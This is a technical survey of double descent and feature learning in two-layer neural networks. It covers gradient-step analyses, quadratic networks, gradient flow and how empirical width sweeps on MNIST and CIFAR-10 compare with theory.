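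Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks After One Gradient Step*, varied $N/n$ and drew inputs from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, each with a few directions of unusually large variance. They proved that replacing the activation with a polynomial of finite degree plus independent noise does not change the limiting training or test error. The required degree depends on the product of the step size and the largest input variance, because high variance along a direction amplifies the effect of small weights in that direction.

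If this product grows as $d^{\,b}$, a polynomial of degree $p$ is enough when $b$ lies between $(p-1)/p$ and $p/(p+1)$. For inputs without special directions, $b = \alpha+\tfrac12$. This condition is only sufficient, so the ends of these intervals are not new transition points. At $\alpha = 0.2$, for example, $b = 0.7$ and the condition guarantees that a cubic polynomial is enough, but Moniri and colleagues show that only the linear spike matters there.

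Demir and Doğan tested the equivalence on two-cluster data with 1,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions, using ReLU, tanh and sigmoid activations. The test errors of the network and a polynomial model agreed closely at every ratio $N/n$ they tried. For these data, the first few polynomial coefficients of an activation are therefore enough to predict how the network's test error changes with width, including any peak.

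The other experiments used $N = n$. A larger product of step size and input variance lowered the error. For a fixed product, the error was lower with a larger input variance and a smaller step size. Mixtures were harder than a single cluster, but the error fell as the high-variance directions of the two clusters became more aligned.

Demir and Doğan also tried classifying T-shirts against trousers, and sandals against ankle boots, using pictures based on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. With 500 training samples, a polynomial model of degree four had nearly the same test error as the network. Here $b$ equals one, just outside the range of the polynomial theorem, so the theory does not guarantee this agreement. But the pictures came from a generative model trained on Fashion-MNIST, and Demir and Doğan centred them, rescaled them and added noise to meet the theory's assumptions.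 The test supports the equivalence for image-like data of this kind, but is weaker evidence for unprocessed photographs.

### A second step on the first layer

One step can find only one direction, and only if the target has a linear part. Moniri and Hassani examined in May 2026 what a second step adds to the first-layer weights. The output weights keep their initial values, and the step sizes are $N^{\alpha_1}$ and $N^{\alpha_2}$, with both exponents below 1/2. The target is a sum of functions, each of a different direction. They showed that the number of spikes depends on the two exponents through

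$$\left\lfloor\frac{\alpha_2}{\tfrac12-\alpha_1}\right\rfloor ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down.

Pooling accounts for this formula too. After the first step, the slope of unit $i$ at sample $j$ depends on $\hat s_j = \langle\hat\beta,x_j\rangle$. Expanding the slope in powers of the first shift shows that the second step moves the unit along the directions

$$\hat\beta_k = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n y_j\,\hat s_j^{\,k}\,x_j .$$

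The term with $k = 0$ repeats the first step. For larger $k$, the distance is of order $N^{\alpha_2-1/2}\,N^{k(\alpha_1-1/2)}$. Squaring this and multiplying by $N$ gives a pooled strength of

$$N^{\,2\alpha_2-k(1-2\alpha_1)},$$

which does not vanish as long as $k$ is at most $\alpha_2/(\tfrac12-\alpha_1)$. On this reading, the formula counts the directions that the second step adds to the first one. With $\alpha_1 = 0.3$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.45$ there are two. If both exponents are equal, the first new direction appears at 1/4 and the second at 1/3, the same points at which a single step brings in the quadratic and cubic terms.

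Whether the new directions are useful depends on the data in the second step. Moniri and Hassani found that with a fresh batch the network can learn only directions along which the target has a linear part. The second step can still help by separating several such directions. If the target depends on two of them, $\hat\beta$ is a combination of the two, weighted by their linear coefficients. In $\hat\beta_1$ each weight is multiplied by the corresponding quadratic coefficient, so $\hat\beta_1$ is usually a different combination. A direction with a linear coefficient of zero is missing from both.

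A second step that reuses the first batch can also find directions without a linear part if the exponents are large enough. Earlier work had shown this benefit for networks much narrower than $d$, and Moniri and Hassani found that it persists when the width is proportional to $d$.

A short calculation suggests why reuse matters. The vector $\hat\beta$ is an average that includes sample $j$ itself. Since $\lVert x_j\rVert^2$ is close to $d$,

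$$\hat s_j \approx \frac dn\,y_j + \text{a part that comes from the other samples}.$$

With three samples per dimension, the projection $\hat s_j$ of each reused input includes a term equal to one third of that input's label $y_j$. The product $y_j\hat s_j$ in $\hat\beta_1$ then contains $y_j^2$, and $\hat\beta_2$ contains $y_j^3$. A power of the label can have a linear part even if the label has none. In a fresh batch, $\hat s_j$ contains no information about $y_j$ beyond what $\hat\beta$ has already learned, so these powers do not arise.

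Let $s$ be the projection of the input on one direction. The target $(s^2-1)+(s^3-3s)$ is uncorrelated with $s$, so a single step misses the direction. The square of the target does correlate with $s$, so $\hat\beta_1$ points partly towards the direction, and one new spike is enough. For the target $s^3-3s$, the square is even and therefore uncorrelated with $s$, but the cube has a linear part, so the network needs the second new spike and therefore larger steps. For an even target such as $s^2-1$, every power is also even, so by this calculation two steps on the same batch still miss the direction.

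## Test error and width when the first layer is fully trained

After one or two gradient steps, most of the first layer is still random. Training it to the end can remove the peak at $N = n$, move it to a much smaller width, or make a narrow network the best choice. The outcome depends mainly on the scale of the weights, the label noise and whether training reuses its samples.

### Training only the first layer

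*Generalization of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of training the same network on Gaussian inputs and a linear target, without a ridge penalty. Gradient descent with very small steps trains either the output weights alone, which gives the random features model, or the first layer alone, with the output weights fixed at random values of $\pm1/\sqrt N$.

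The contrast is clearest with a linear activation. The table lists the values of their formulas for $d = 2n$, a target of variance 16 and label noise of variance 1. Always predicting zero gives a risk of 16.

| $N/n$ | Risk, output layer trained | Risk, first layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 99 | 9 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 |
| 5 | 11.3 | 9 |
| limit | 9 | 9 |

A two-layer linear network computes $\langle b, x\rangle$ for a single vector $b = \sum_i a_i w_i$. If we train only the first layer, starting from zero, gradient descent can move $b$ in any direction and finds the minimum-norm fit to the raw inputs at every width. If we train only the output weights, $b$ must be a combination of $N$ random vectors. The resulting fit is badly conditioned near $N = n$ and reaches the risk of 9 only at infinite width.

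With a nonlinear activation, the result depends on the size of the initial weights. For smooth, increasing activations, Ba and colleagues proved that the risk is again independent of width in two cases:

- The initial weights are tiny. All units then move along nearly the same direction, and the input to each unit ends up of order $1/\sqrt N$. Over so small a range the activation is almost a straight line, so the network has the risk of minimum-norm least squares on the raw inputs.
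- The initial weights are larger than usual. Each unit then moves very little compared with its starting weights, so training is lazy. The fit amounts to ridge regression on the raw inputs, with a penalty of $d$ times the variance of the activation's slope divided by its squared mean.

In the earlier noisy example, with $n/d = 3$, a linear target of variance 1 and label noise of variance 0.5, the tiny weights give a risk of 0.25. The large weights give 0.21 for the softplus activation, a smooth version of the ReLU. (The calculation here uses twice the noise term printed in the theorem, because the printed term would contradict the exact result for a linear activation.) At $n = d$, the risk with tiny weights is infinite, because least squares on the raw inputs has its own threshold there, while the risk with large weights is 0.59. The risk can therefore still peak as the number of samples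 varies, and widening the network does not change that peak.

Simulations of sigmoid and softplus networks agreed with both formulas at widths from $0.2n$ to $2n$. Ba and colleagues also fitted ReLU networks to a target that was itself a ReLU network with $d$ hidden units. The error peaked at $N = n$ when they trained the output layer and showed no double descent when they trained the first layer.

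This does not rule out double descent in trained networks. Counting parameters puts the interpolation threshold at $N \approx n/d$, which is a fixed number of units in the proportional limit. The theorems cover widths proportional to $n$, so they would not cover a peak at three or eight units, as Ba and colleagues acknowledge. The smaller bump that Adlam and Pennington found near $N = n$ is absent because it came from the output weights, which are not trained here. Under both initialisations the network does no better than a linear model, so extra units add nothing useful, and a fair test of width needs a network that learns nonlinear features.

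### One pass over the data

In their work on stochastic gradient descent, Demir and Doğan train both layers of such a network. Each step uses one fresh sample, and no sample appears twice. The target depends on a single direction $w_*$, and the output carries a factor of $1/N$. With prediction error $e = f(x) - y$ and step size $\eta$, each step changes the weights of unit $i$ by

$$-\frac{\eta}{N}\,e\,a_i\,\sigma'(\langle w_i,x\rangle)\,x .$$

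One-pass training has no interpolation threshold because the network never returns to a sample to fit its noise exactly. It also avoids the badly conditioned fit that causes the double descent peak in regression. The error on each new sample, measured before the network trains on it, is an unbiased estimate of the test error.

Width still matters through the factor $1/N$. The part of each change along $w_*$ has a consistent sign and a size of about $\eta/N$, so after $n$ samples the aligned weight of one unit has grown by roughly

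$$\frac{\eta\,n}{N}.$$

With the data and the step size fixed, each unit's alignment is about $\eta n/N$, so doubling the width halves it. Summing the squared alignments over all $N$ units gives a pooled signal of about $\eta^2n^2/N$, which also falls as the width grows. The output weights change by about $\eta n/N$ as well, so when $N$ is much larger than $\eta n$, training hardly changes the network's function. A plot of test error against width at a fixed step size would therefore show very wide networks doing badly simply because they are undertrained. Keeping $\eta/N$ fixed as the width grows avoids this. Demir and Doğan work in the proportional limit, where $n/N$ is fixed and every unit aligns by an amount that does not vanish.

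They proved that, for smooth and bounded activations, a simpler process has the same limiting test error throughout training. In this process, the part of the first layer orthogonal to $w_*$ receives Gaussian updates with matching mean and covariance. In simulations with $d = 500$ and 10,000 samples, the simpler process followed the test-error curves of real training at several values of $N/d$, but these runs did not test which width is best.

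### Shared noise from the same updates

The updates also leave a spike in the orthogonal part of the first layer, as noted in the discussion of shared noise. A rough calculation explains its size. Every update contains the factor $a_i$, so each sample pushes all the units along the same input in proportion to their output weights. The pushes along $w_*$ add up in proportion to $n$. The orthogonal parts of the inputs point in random directions, so their sum has a length of only about $\sqrt{nd}$. The squared ratio of the second to the first is

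$$\frac{nd}{n^2} = \frac dn .$$

In the simulation with $N = d = 1{,}000$ and $n = 2{,}000$, this ratio is one half. Demir and Doğan measured a spike whose variance per unit was about 40% of the mean squared aligned weight. The corresponding eigenvalue was 63, far above the edge of 4 for the initial random weights. Halving the dimension, width and sample size together roughly halved the eigenvalue and left the share per unit almost unchanged, so the spike is not a finite-size effect.

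This is the training-time counterpart of the noise in the direction $\hat\beta$ learned by a single gradient step. It can be harmful because the readout weights the units by the same $a_i$ that shaped the pattern. Demir and Doğan show, in a Gaussian approximation to the trained network, that the spike adds variance to the prediction whenever the readout, weighted by the slope of each unit, overlaps with it. They also find that the aligned weights quickly become nearly proportional to the output weights. If the signal and the shared noise had the same pattern across units, the earlier formula for shared noise would cap the pooled signal at $1/0.4 = 2.5$, however wide the network. By the rough calculation, the cap is about $n/d$, so more samples would raise it.

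The experiment with frozen directions used $N = d = 300$, ReLU units, a tanh target and 6,000 samples. Final test error was highest for random features, lower after one large gradient step, and lower still with ordinary training of both layers. It was lowest when the aligned weights and the length of each unit's orthogonal part were trained while the orthogonal direction stayed fixed at its initial value. Alignment grew at a similar rate with and without freezing, so the gain did not come from learning the target direction faster.

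The comparison does not isolate the effect of the spike, because freezing also stopped the orthogonal parts from growing longer. It also requires knowing $w_*$, which a practitioner does not, so it is useful as a diagnosis rather than as a training method. Demir and Doğan then fixed the lengths as well and forced the aligned weights to be proportional to the output weights. This reduced the number of trainable parameters from 90,300 to 301, with essentially the same test error as the frozen version.

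### A network whose width limits its rank

Training that reuses a fixed set of samples brings back the interpolation threshold. Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026), in *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*, derive the test error in this setting for a network that does learn features. Its activation is a centred square and its output weights are all equal:

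$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{\langle w_i,x\rangle^2 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2}{d}.$$

Collecting the weights in one matrix gives

$$f(x) = \frac{x^\top S x - \operatorname{tr} S}{\sqrt d}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{\sqrt{Nd}}\sum_{i=1}^N w_iw_i^\top .$$

Each unit adds a rank-one matrix to $S$, so $S$ has rank at most $N$. Width therefore limits how many directions the network can use, and units beyond $N = d$ allow no new functions. A ridge penalty on the weights becomes a penalty on the sum of the eigenvalues of $S$, which favours low-rank matrices.

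The target has the same form, with a matrix $S_*$ whose eigenvalues are $\sqrt d\,v_i$. The strengths $v_i$ fall as $i^{-\gamma}$, so the first few directions matter most. The labels have noise of variance $\tau^2$. Unlike the random features model with $n$ proportional to $d$, this network can learn its quadratic target from far fewer than $d^2$ samples, because training finds a few strong directions instead of estimating every quadratic coefficient.

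At the minimum of the penalised training error, the theory predicts the learned matrix by a simple recipe:

1. Start from $S_*$ and add a random symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues fill the interval from $-2\delta$ to $2\delta$.
2. Subtract a constant from every eigenvalue, which is the effect of the ridge penalty.
3. Keep the $N$ largest eigenvalues, drop any that are negative, and set the rest to zero.

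The noise level depends on the risk $R$ of the network itself,

$$\delta^2 = \frac{d^2}{4n}\,(\tau^2 + R),$$

so the error has to be found self-consistently. The random matrix stands for everything that finite, noisy data leave uncertain.

### Which directions the data can reveal

A direction of the target leaves a visible spike in the noisy matrix only if its eigenvalue $\sqrt d\,v_i$ exceeds $\delta$. Substituting the noise level turns this into

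$$\frac{(n/d)\,v_i^2}{\tau^2 + R} > \frac14 .$$

Nguyen and Barbier's Bayes-optimal theory, described earlier, has a condition of the same form. A Bayes-optimal predictor uses the data as well as any method can when the distribution of targets is known, so this suggests that the threshold is not just a weakness of ridge-penalised training. In both theories, directions below the threshold cannot combine their signal strengths to exceed it.

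The condition also shows what label noise costs. Take $\gamma = 1.25$ and $n/d = 100$, and ignore constant factors. With noisy labels, $\tau^2$ dominates the denominator, and the number of learnable directions is about

$$(n/d)^{1/(2\gamma)} = 100^{0.4} \approx 6 .$$

With clean labels, the only noise is the part of the target not yet learned. Each direction learned lowers $R$, which makes the next one easier to find. This continues until the network has learned about $n/d = 100$ directions.

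In the quadratic network, width affects this condition only through $R$. Adding units can bring a weak direction above the threshold only if it also lowers the error from other sources. If the extra units fit noise, $R$ rises and the threshold becomes harder to pass.

### Error against width with almost no ridge

Girardin and colleagues give the risk as a power of $d$ for widths and sample sizes that are also powers of $d$. The next table applies their law to $\gamma = 1.25$, $n = d^{1.5}$, noisy labels and a very small ridge. The numbers are for $d = 10{,}000$, which means a million samples, with all constant factors set to one.

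| Width | $N$ for $d = 10{,}000$ | Risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d^{0.1}$ | 3 | $d^{-0.15}$ | 0.25 |
| $d^{0.2}$ | 6 | $d^{-0.3}$ | 0.06 |
| $d^{0.35}$ | 25 | $d^{-0.15}$ | 0.25 |
| $d^{0.5}$ | 100 | order one | 1 |
| $d^{0.6}$ | 250 | $d^{-0.1}$ | 0.40 |
| $d^{0.7}$ | 630 | $d^{-0.2}$ | 0.16 |
| $d$ | 10,000 | $d^{-0.2}$ | 0.16 |

Up to width $N = d^{0.2}$, every unit learns a real direction of the target, and together the units learn the $N$ strongest. The test error is the total squared strength of the remaining directions, which falls as $N^{1-2\gamma} = N^{-1.5}$.

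As the width grows from there to $d^{0.5}$, the network can learn no further directions from the data, so the additional units fit label noise. The theory gives a risk of about $2\tau^2Nd/n$, which is proportional to the number of weights per sample, much as in ordinary least squares below its threshold. At $N = d^{0.5}$ the network has as many weights as samples, $Nd = n$, and the error peaks.

For widths $N$ between $d^{0.5}$ and $d^{0.7}$, the network fits all the labels, and its risk is mainly $\tau^2n/(2Nd)$. The second descent follows from the same arithmetic as pooling. As $N$ grows, the exact fit spreads the noise over more eigenvalues, each of which shrinks as $1/N$. Their squares shrink as $1/N^2$, so the sum of $N$ squares is of order $1/N$.

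When the width $N$ exceeds $d^{0.7}$, the eigenvalue penalty favours a matrix of rank lower than $N$, so adding units has no effect and the risk stays at $d^{-0.2}$.

Here the narrow network at the first minimum has a lower test error than any network in the second descent. But the gap is only a factor of $d^{0.1}$, or 2.5 at $d = 10{,}000$, and the constants left out of the table could be that large. The best width grows in proportion to $(n/d)^{1/(2\gamma)}$, so with this spectrum it increases about threefold when the number of samples increases sixteenfold.

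The order-one value at the peak applies as the threshold is approached from either side. Exactly at the threshold, the predicted error scales as the ridge strength to the power $-2/3$, so a ridge a thousand times weaker makes the peak a hundred times higher. The calculation puts the threshold at $n = 2Nd$. The factor of 2 is doubtful, because a network with $Nd$ weights cannot exactly fit more than $Nd$ labels with independent noise. The powers in the table do not depend on this factor.

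### When a wide quadratic network does as well

For the same spectrum and noisy labels, if $n$ grows faster than $d$ but more slowly than $d^{1.4}$, the test error after the second descent scales as the same power of $d$ as at the first minimum, so which width is better depends on constant factors. Girardin and colleagues give an example with $d = 400$, about 26,500 samples and $\gamma = 0.6$. As they reduced the label noise, the best width jumped from the first minimum to the start of the flat stretch.

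When $n$ is between $d^2$ and $d^{3.5}$, the test error rises from its minimum until $N = d$ and then stays constant, so it has no second descent.

With clean labels, the rise disappears. In the example, the error falls as $N^{-1.5}$ until $N = d^{0.5}$, where it is of order $d^{-0.75}$, and it stays at that order for larger widths. The hump in the noisy curve therefore comes entirely from fitting label noise. In the random features model, however, the error peaks even with clean labels.

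Tuning the ridge also removes the hump, as it does for random features. The best strength, measured as a penalty on the eigenvalues of $S$, is of order $\sqrt n/d$. With this penalty, the error in the example falls to $d^{-0.3}$ at $N = d^{0.2}$ and remains of that order for every larger width. This matches the best rate any method can achieve, so in this network a wide model with a tuned penalty and a narrow model with almost none have the same error up to constants. For the penalty on the weights, the best strength falls as $1/\sqrt N$, so using one value at all widths would penalise wide networks too heavily.

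Girardin and colleagues add a third method, which trains a network of width $d$ and then keeps only the largest eigenvalues of $S$. Keeping about $d^{0.2}$ of them also gives a risk of order $d^{-0.3}$. At width $d$ the training problem has no bad local minima. The method takes a single training run, whereas narrow networks and tuned penalties usually need several to find the right setting.

### How far to trust the quadratic theory

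These laws come from the replica method and related heuristic calculations, so they are predictions, not theorems. Girardin and colleagues assume without proof that equations derived for $n$ of order $d^2$ hold for much smaller samples, and that the rank limit, which makes the training problem non-convex, does not invalidate the method. A standard stability check supports the second assumption while the network learns only real directions, and again on the flat stretch. The check fails by a factor of order $\log d$ where the cutoff at the $N$-th eigenvalue falls among the noise, which happens on both sides of the peak, so the hump is the least certain part of the curve.

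In simulations with $d = 400$ and $\gamma = 1.25$, the test error of trained networks closely matched the theory at widths from one unit upwards. As width grew, the error first fell at the predicted rate, and it was lowest at a finite width. When Girardin and colleagues chose the best width for each sample size, the error fell with $n$ at the Bayes-optimal rate. The ridge in these runs was a tenth of $\sqrt n/d$, which is on the scale at which the penalty starts to matter. The simulations are therefore a good test of the theory's equations, but a weaker test of the very high peak predicted for a vanishing ridge. The Gaussian inputs and the quadratic target also suit the network perfectly, and Girardin and colleagues do not expect the exact exponents to carry over to realistic deep networks.

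### Whether gradient descent finds the predicted solution

The theory above describes the global minimum of the penalised training error, but training a narrow network might stop at a solution with a higher penalised error. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) analyse training by gradient descent with very small steps. They let $N$ and the rank of the target grow in proportion to $d$, and $n$ in proportion to $d^2$. Their equations for the end of training agree with those of Girardin and colleagues.

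They find a critical width, $N_{\min}$, which is usually below $d$. It is the number of positive eigenvalues of the learned matrix, obtained by solving the equations for a network with $N \ge d$. Any network with at least $N_{\min}$ units reaches the same solution, which is the global minimum over matrices of every rank. This was not obvious, because training might still fail to find the best matrix even when the network has enough units to represent it.

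A stronger ridge penalty lowers $N_{\min}$ because it sets more eigenvalues to zero. Label noise tends to raise $N_{\min}$, especially with many samples, because fitting the noise uses extra directions.

Below $N_{\min}$ the solution uses all $N$ units and depends on the width. Martin and colleagues argue that gradient descent still finds the best solution available at that width. They add a little random noise to the training, work out where the weights settle, and let the noise go to zero. The weights then concentrate on global minima, at the same solution as gradient descent without noise. The argument assumes that the effect of the distant past on training dies away, which they have not proved.

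Networks below the critical width converge more slowly. In the high-dimensional limit, the squared distance from the final matrix falls as $t^{-1}$ with training time $t$, compared with $t^{-3}$ above the critical width. Cutting that distance by a factor of 1,000 therefore means multiplying the training time by 1,000 below the critical width, but only by 10 above it. Simulations with $d = 100$ closely matched the predicted errors and eigenvalues, including for a network with 35 units and a target of rank 30. That network was below the critical width at most of the sample sizes tested.

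Martin and colleagues also find double descent as the number of samples grows. With enough label noise and a weak ridge, the test error at a fixed width rises as data are added, peaks near the interpolation threshold and then falls. A stronger ridge flattens the peak. The error can also rise late in a single training run, especially with noisy labels, so stopping early would help. For clean labels, they derive how many samples are needed to recover the target exactly as the ridge goes to zero. This number depends on the widths of both the target and the network. With unlimited data and a vanishing ridge, any network with at least as many units as the target's rank recovers the target, and adding more units makes no difference.

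The width that minimises test error can be much smaller than the critical width for optimisation. In the worked example with $n = d^{1.5}$, the test error is lowest at about $N = d^{0.2}$, while the solution keeps changing until about $N = d^{0.7}$. At $d = 10{,}000$ these widths are roughly 6 and 630 units. The wider network trains more easily and reaches a lower penalised training error, but without a stronger ridge, many of its extra directions fit noise.

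## How measured curves compare with the theory

The theory predicts where test error peaks as width increases, how high the peak is, how fast the error falls past it, and which width is best. Width sweeps on real images agree well with the predicted location of the peak, but only partly with the other three predictions. Some of the disagreement comes from the experiments, because changing a network's width also changes how fast it trains and how strongly a given penalty acts on it.

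### What a sweep has to control

Most software leaves out the scale factor $\alpha_N$ and instead gives the initial output weights a typical size of $1/\sqrt N$. Let $e_j$ be the current error on sample $j$ and $h_i(x)$ the output of hidden unit $i$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on the output weights then changes the prediction at $x$ by an amount proportional to

$$\eta\sum_{j=1}^n e_j\sum_{i=1}^N h_i(x)\,h_i(x_j).$$

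The inner sum has $N$ terms, so the same step size changes a wide network's predictions faster, roughly in proportion to $N$. With the $1/N$ output factor in Demir and Doğan's analysis, a wide network's predictions instead change more slowly, and a constant step size leaves it undertrained.

The remaining settings determine which prediction a sweep can test:

- Without a ridge penalty, and with training to an exact fit, the curve should show the interpolation peak and then a fall of order $1/N$.
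- With a ridge tuned at each width, random features theory predicts neither a peak nor a rise. Using one ridge strength at every width tests neither prediction.
- Label noise should raise the peak. In the quadratic network, it is also what allows a narrow network to beat a wide one.
- A larger training set should move the peak to a larger width, in proportion to $n$.
- Stopping every network after the same number of epochs (passes through the training data) adds a hidden form of regularisation, whose strength varies with width.

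### The early curves

The MNIST curve that made double descent popular came from networks with one hidden layer and ten outputs, which Belkin and colleagues trained on 4,000 images. With 784 input pixels and $N$ hidden units, such a network has $795N + 10$ parameters, including biases. It must fit ten numbers for each image, or 40,000 in total, so the interpolation threshold is at about 50 hidden units. The initialization procedure changed partway through the sweep, as Allerbo and Schön pointed out, so the curve on its own is weak evidence for a second descent.

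Nakkiran, Kaplun and others then swept the width of much deeper networks in *Deep double descent*. They found the peak most pronounced when some training labels were wrong, though it could also appear with the original labels. They also found that test error can rise and fall again with the number of samples or the length of training. Gu (2024) reviews these results in *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* and reuses one of their designs, a convolutional network whose four stages have $k$, $2k$, $4k$ and $8k$ channels, with $k$ from 1 to 64. All these networks have more than two layers, so the results support the theory's account of label noise but do not test its formulas.

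### The position of the peak

Kim, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*, repeated the MNIST sweep with 4,000 images and both layers trained. The second descent began at about 50 hidden units, as expected from the parameter count, and continued to about 1,000.

However, the count depends on the loss function. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* reports that with squared error and $K$ outputs, the test loss peaks when the number of parameters reaches $Kn$. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it peaks at about $n$. For ten classes and 4,000 images, switching from squared error to cross-entropy lowers the threshold from 50 hidden units to 5.

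Most of the theory in earlier sections assumes squared error, so it does not predict the second position. Counting independent directions gives a different threshold, $(K-1)n$, because cross-entropy uses class probabilities that must add up to one, so each sample constrains $K-1$ directions. The paper's explanation is that the loss becomes almost flat in every direction as the probability of each correct class approaches one. Near $n$ parameters, the whole Hessian shrinks towards zero, and training slows so much that the training loss is still above $10^{-5}$ after 80,000 epochs, while other networks reach exactly zero in 40,000. This describes the peak, but the paper does not explain why training ends up at such flat points.

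### Missing peaks

In the random features model without a ridge penalty, the error at $N = n$ is infinite even when the labels are clean, but trained networks often show no peak.

In *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026) trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 10,000 units on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 MNIST images. Test error fell steadily with width at every sample size, and fell faster with more data. They say there is no peak because ten or fewer units are enough to classify every training set perfectly, which would put nearly all the tested widths past the threshold.

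That is hard to believe for 60,000 images. Ten units have only 7,960 weights, and in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, a network with three hidden layers of eight units reached only 97.1% training accuracy on 10,000 images. By parameter count, the threshold for 60,000 images is about 75 units for cross-entropy and 755 for squared error. Both widths are well inside the sweep, so the theory seems to predict a peak that the measurements do not show.

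*Implicit Regularization* also reports its own width sweep, from 8 to 1,024 units per layer, with 10,000 images and five random starts at each width. The number of parameters passes $n$ between 8 and 16 units and $10n$ between 64 and 128. Test error falls through both ranges, and the curve has only one descent, although the paper presents it as double descent.

Several causes could hide a peak here:

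- **Classification error.** A network can predict numbers that are far too large and still rank the correct class first. In the cross-entropy experiment with 40,000 epochs, the test loss shot up at the threshold while the classification error rose only slightly.
- **Short training.** Karakasis and Sidiropoulos stopped as soon as a network classified every training image correctly, which can happen long before it fits the labels exactly. The networks in *Implicit Regularization* trained for 60 to 80 epochs. Stopping early limits the size of the weights, much as a ridge does.
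- **Feature learning.** In the quadratic network, the hump in the test error disappears when the labels are clean, and MNIST has few wrong labels.

The structure of real images is a less likely cause. The formula of Simon and colleagues accounts for that structure through eigenvalues measured from the data, and it closely predicted the errors of fixed-feature networks on CIFAR-10. Of the other three causes, the choice of classification error has the most direct support, because the same trained networks show a high peak in one error measure and a low peak in the other. Neither MNIST sweep can separate the effect of short training from that of feature learning. A sweep with squared error and much longer training could, especially if some labels were deliberately corrupted.

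### The rate of the second descent

Theory predicts that far past the threshold, the excess over the infinite-width error falls as $1/N$. *Implicit Regularization* gives enough numbers for a rough check. The table shows its test errors for two training sets and, for the smaller set, the relative weight movement, which is the length of the total weight change divided by the length of the initial weight vector. The last column is an estimate based on the standard initialisation of the software used.

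| Units per layer | Test error, $n = 10{,}000$ | Test error, $n = 5{,}000$ | Relative movement | Estimated total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.6% | 8.4% | 0.94 | 5.6 |
| 64 | 3.9% | 7.4% | 0.69 | 5.7 |
| 128 | 3.3% | 7.1% | 0.49 | 5.6 |
| 256 | 3.3% | 6.9% | 0.35 | 5.6 |
| 1,024 | 3.2% | 6.5% | 0.17 | 5.6 |
| 4,096 | – | 6.1% | 0.083 | 5.3 |

With 10,000 images, the error levels off at about 3.1%. The excess over that level is 1.5 percentage points at 32 units, 0.8 at 64 and 0.2 at 128. These values are close to a $1/N$ law, given that repeated runs differ by 0.1 or 0.2 points.

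With 5,000 images, the error is still falling at 4,096 units. A plateau plus a multiple of $1/N$, fitted to the first and last rows, predicts 6.4% at 256 units, half a point below the measured value. Replacing $1/N$ with $1/\sqrt N$ gives 6.8%, much closer to the measurement. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* also found the slower $1/\sqrt N$ rate in deep image classifiers.

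The argument for $1/N$ assumes that the average function over initial weights does not change with width. That may not hold here, because the step size stayed the same while the width grew 128-fold, and wider networks may have learned systematically different functions. Averaging the predictions of several networks at each width, as Geiger and colleagues did on MNIST, would test this. It removes the error due to random initial weights but not a change in the average function.

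### What small weight movement means

Relative movement falls 11.3-fold between 32 and 4,096 units, almost exactly the square root of the 128-fold increase in width. *Implicit Regularization* cites this as a sign that wide networks approach lazy training.

Most of the fall, however, comes from the denominator. The standard initialisation draws each weight with variance $1/(3n)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to its unit. In a network with three hidden layers of width $N$, the vector of all initial weights has a squared length of about $N + 4$, so its length grows from 6 to 64 over the sweep, while the total movement hardly changes.

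Lazy training predicts a constant total. If the movement of each unit's weights did not shrink with width, the total would grow as $\sqrt N$. The features can still change, because many small changes can add up to a strong signal if they point in the same direction. In the theory of one gradient step, a spike emerges from the random first-layer weights once the total squared shift $\theta^2$ exceeds $\sqrt{N/d}$, in units where each initial weight vector has length one. At 4,096 units and 784 pixels, this threshold is 2.3. If a third of the squared movement happened in the first layer, it would be about 28 in those units, and a tenth of that along a single direction would be enough for a spike.

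The theory covers one step on Gaussian inputs, so the comparison is rough. Most of the weights in the widest networks are also outside the first layer. A better test of feature learning would measure the direction of the change as well as its length, for example through the singular values of the first-layer weights.

### The late rise under label noise

In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found that label noise can make the error rise again at large width, after the second descent. They call this the final ascent. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on subsets of 3,000 MNIST images and 34-layer residual networks on subsets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, after shuffling some of the training labels.

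On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, the test loss followed an ordinary double descent when the penalty on the squared weights had strength 0.0005. At strength 0.001, the loss rose again for the widest networks. On MNIST with 60% noise, more data removed this late rise, which appeared when networks were trained on a twentieth of the images but not when they were trained on half of them.

Their explanation is that the variance due to label noise keeps growing with width. They derive it for a network with a random first layer, a linear activation and a linear target of variance one, in the limit where $n/d$ is very large but the noise-to-sample ratio $\kappa = \sigma^2 d/n$ stays fixed. Let $t_1,\dots,t_d$ be the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, where the rows of $W$ are the first-layer weight vectors, and let $\lambda_0$ be the ridge penalty divided by $n$, for features of variance one. Their bias and variance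 terms then add up to

$$\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^d\frac{\lambda_0^2+\kappa\,t_k^2}{(t_k+\lambda_0)^2}.$$

The first term in the numerator is lost signal and the second is fitted noise. The eigenvalues average $N/d$, so they grow with width. If $\lambda_0$ stays the same, it becomes negligible next to them, and the fit approaches plain least squares, whose risk is $\kappa$. So the noise variance grows because a fixed penalty has less effect in a wider network.

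The table evaluates the formula for $\kappa = 0.5$. The fixed ridge has $\lambda_0 = 1$.

| $N/d$ | No ridge | Fixed ridge | Ridge tuned at each width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

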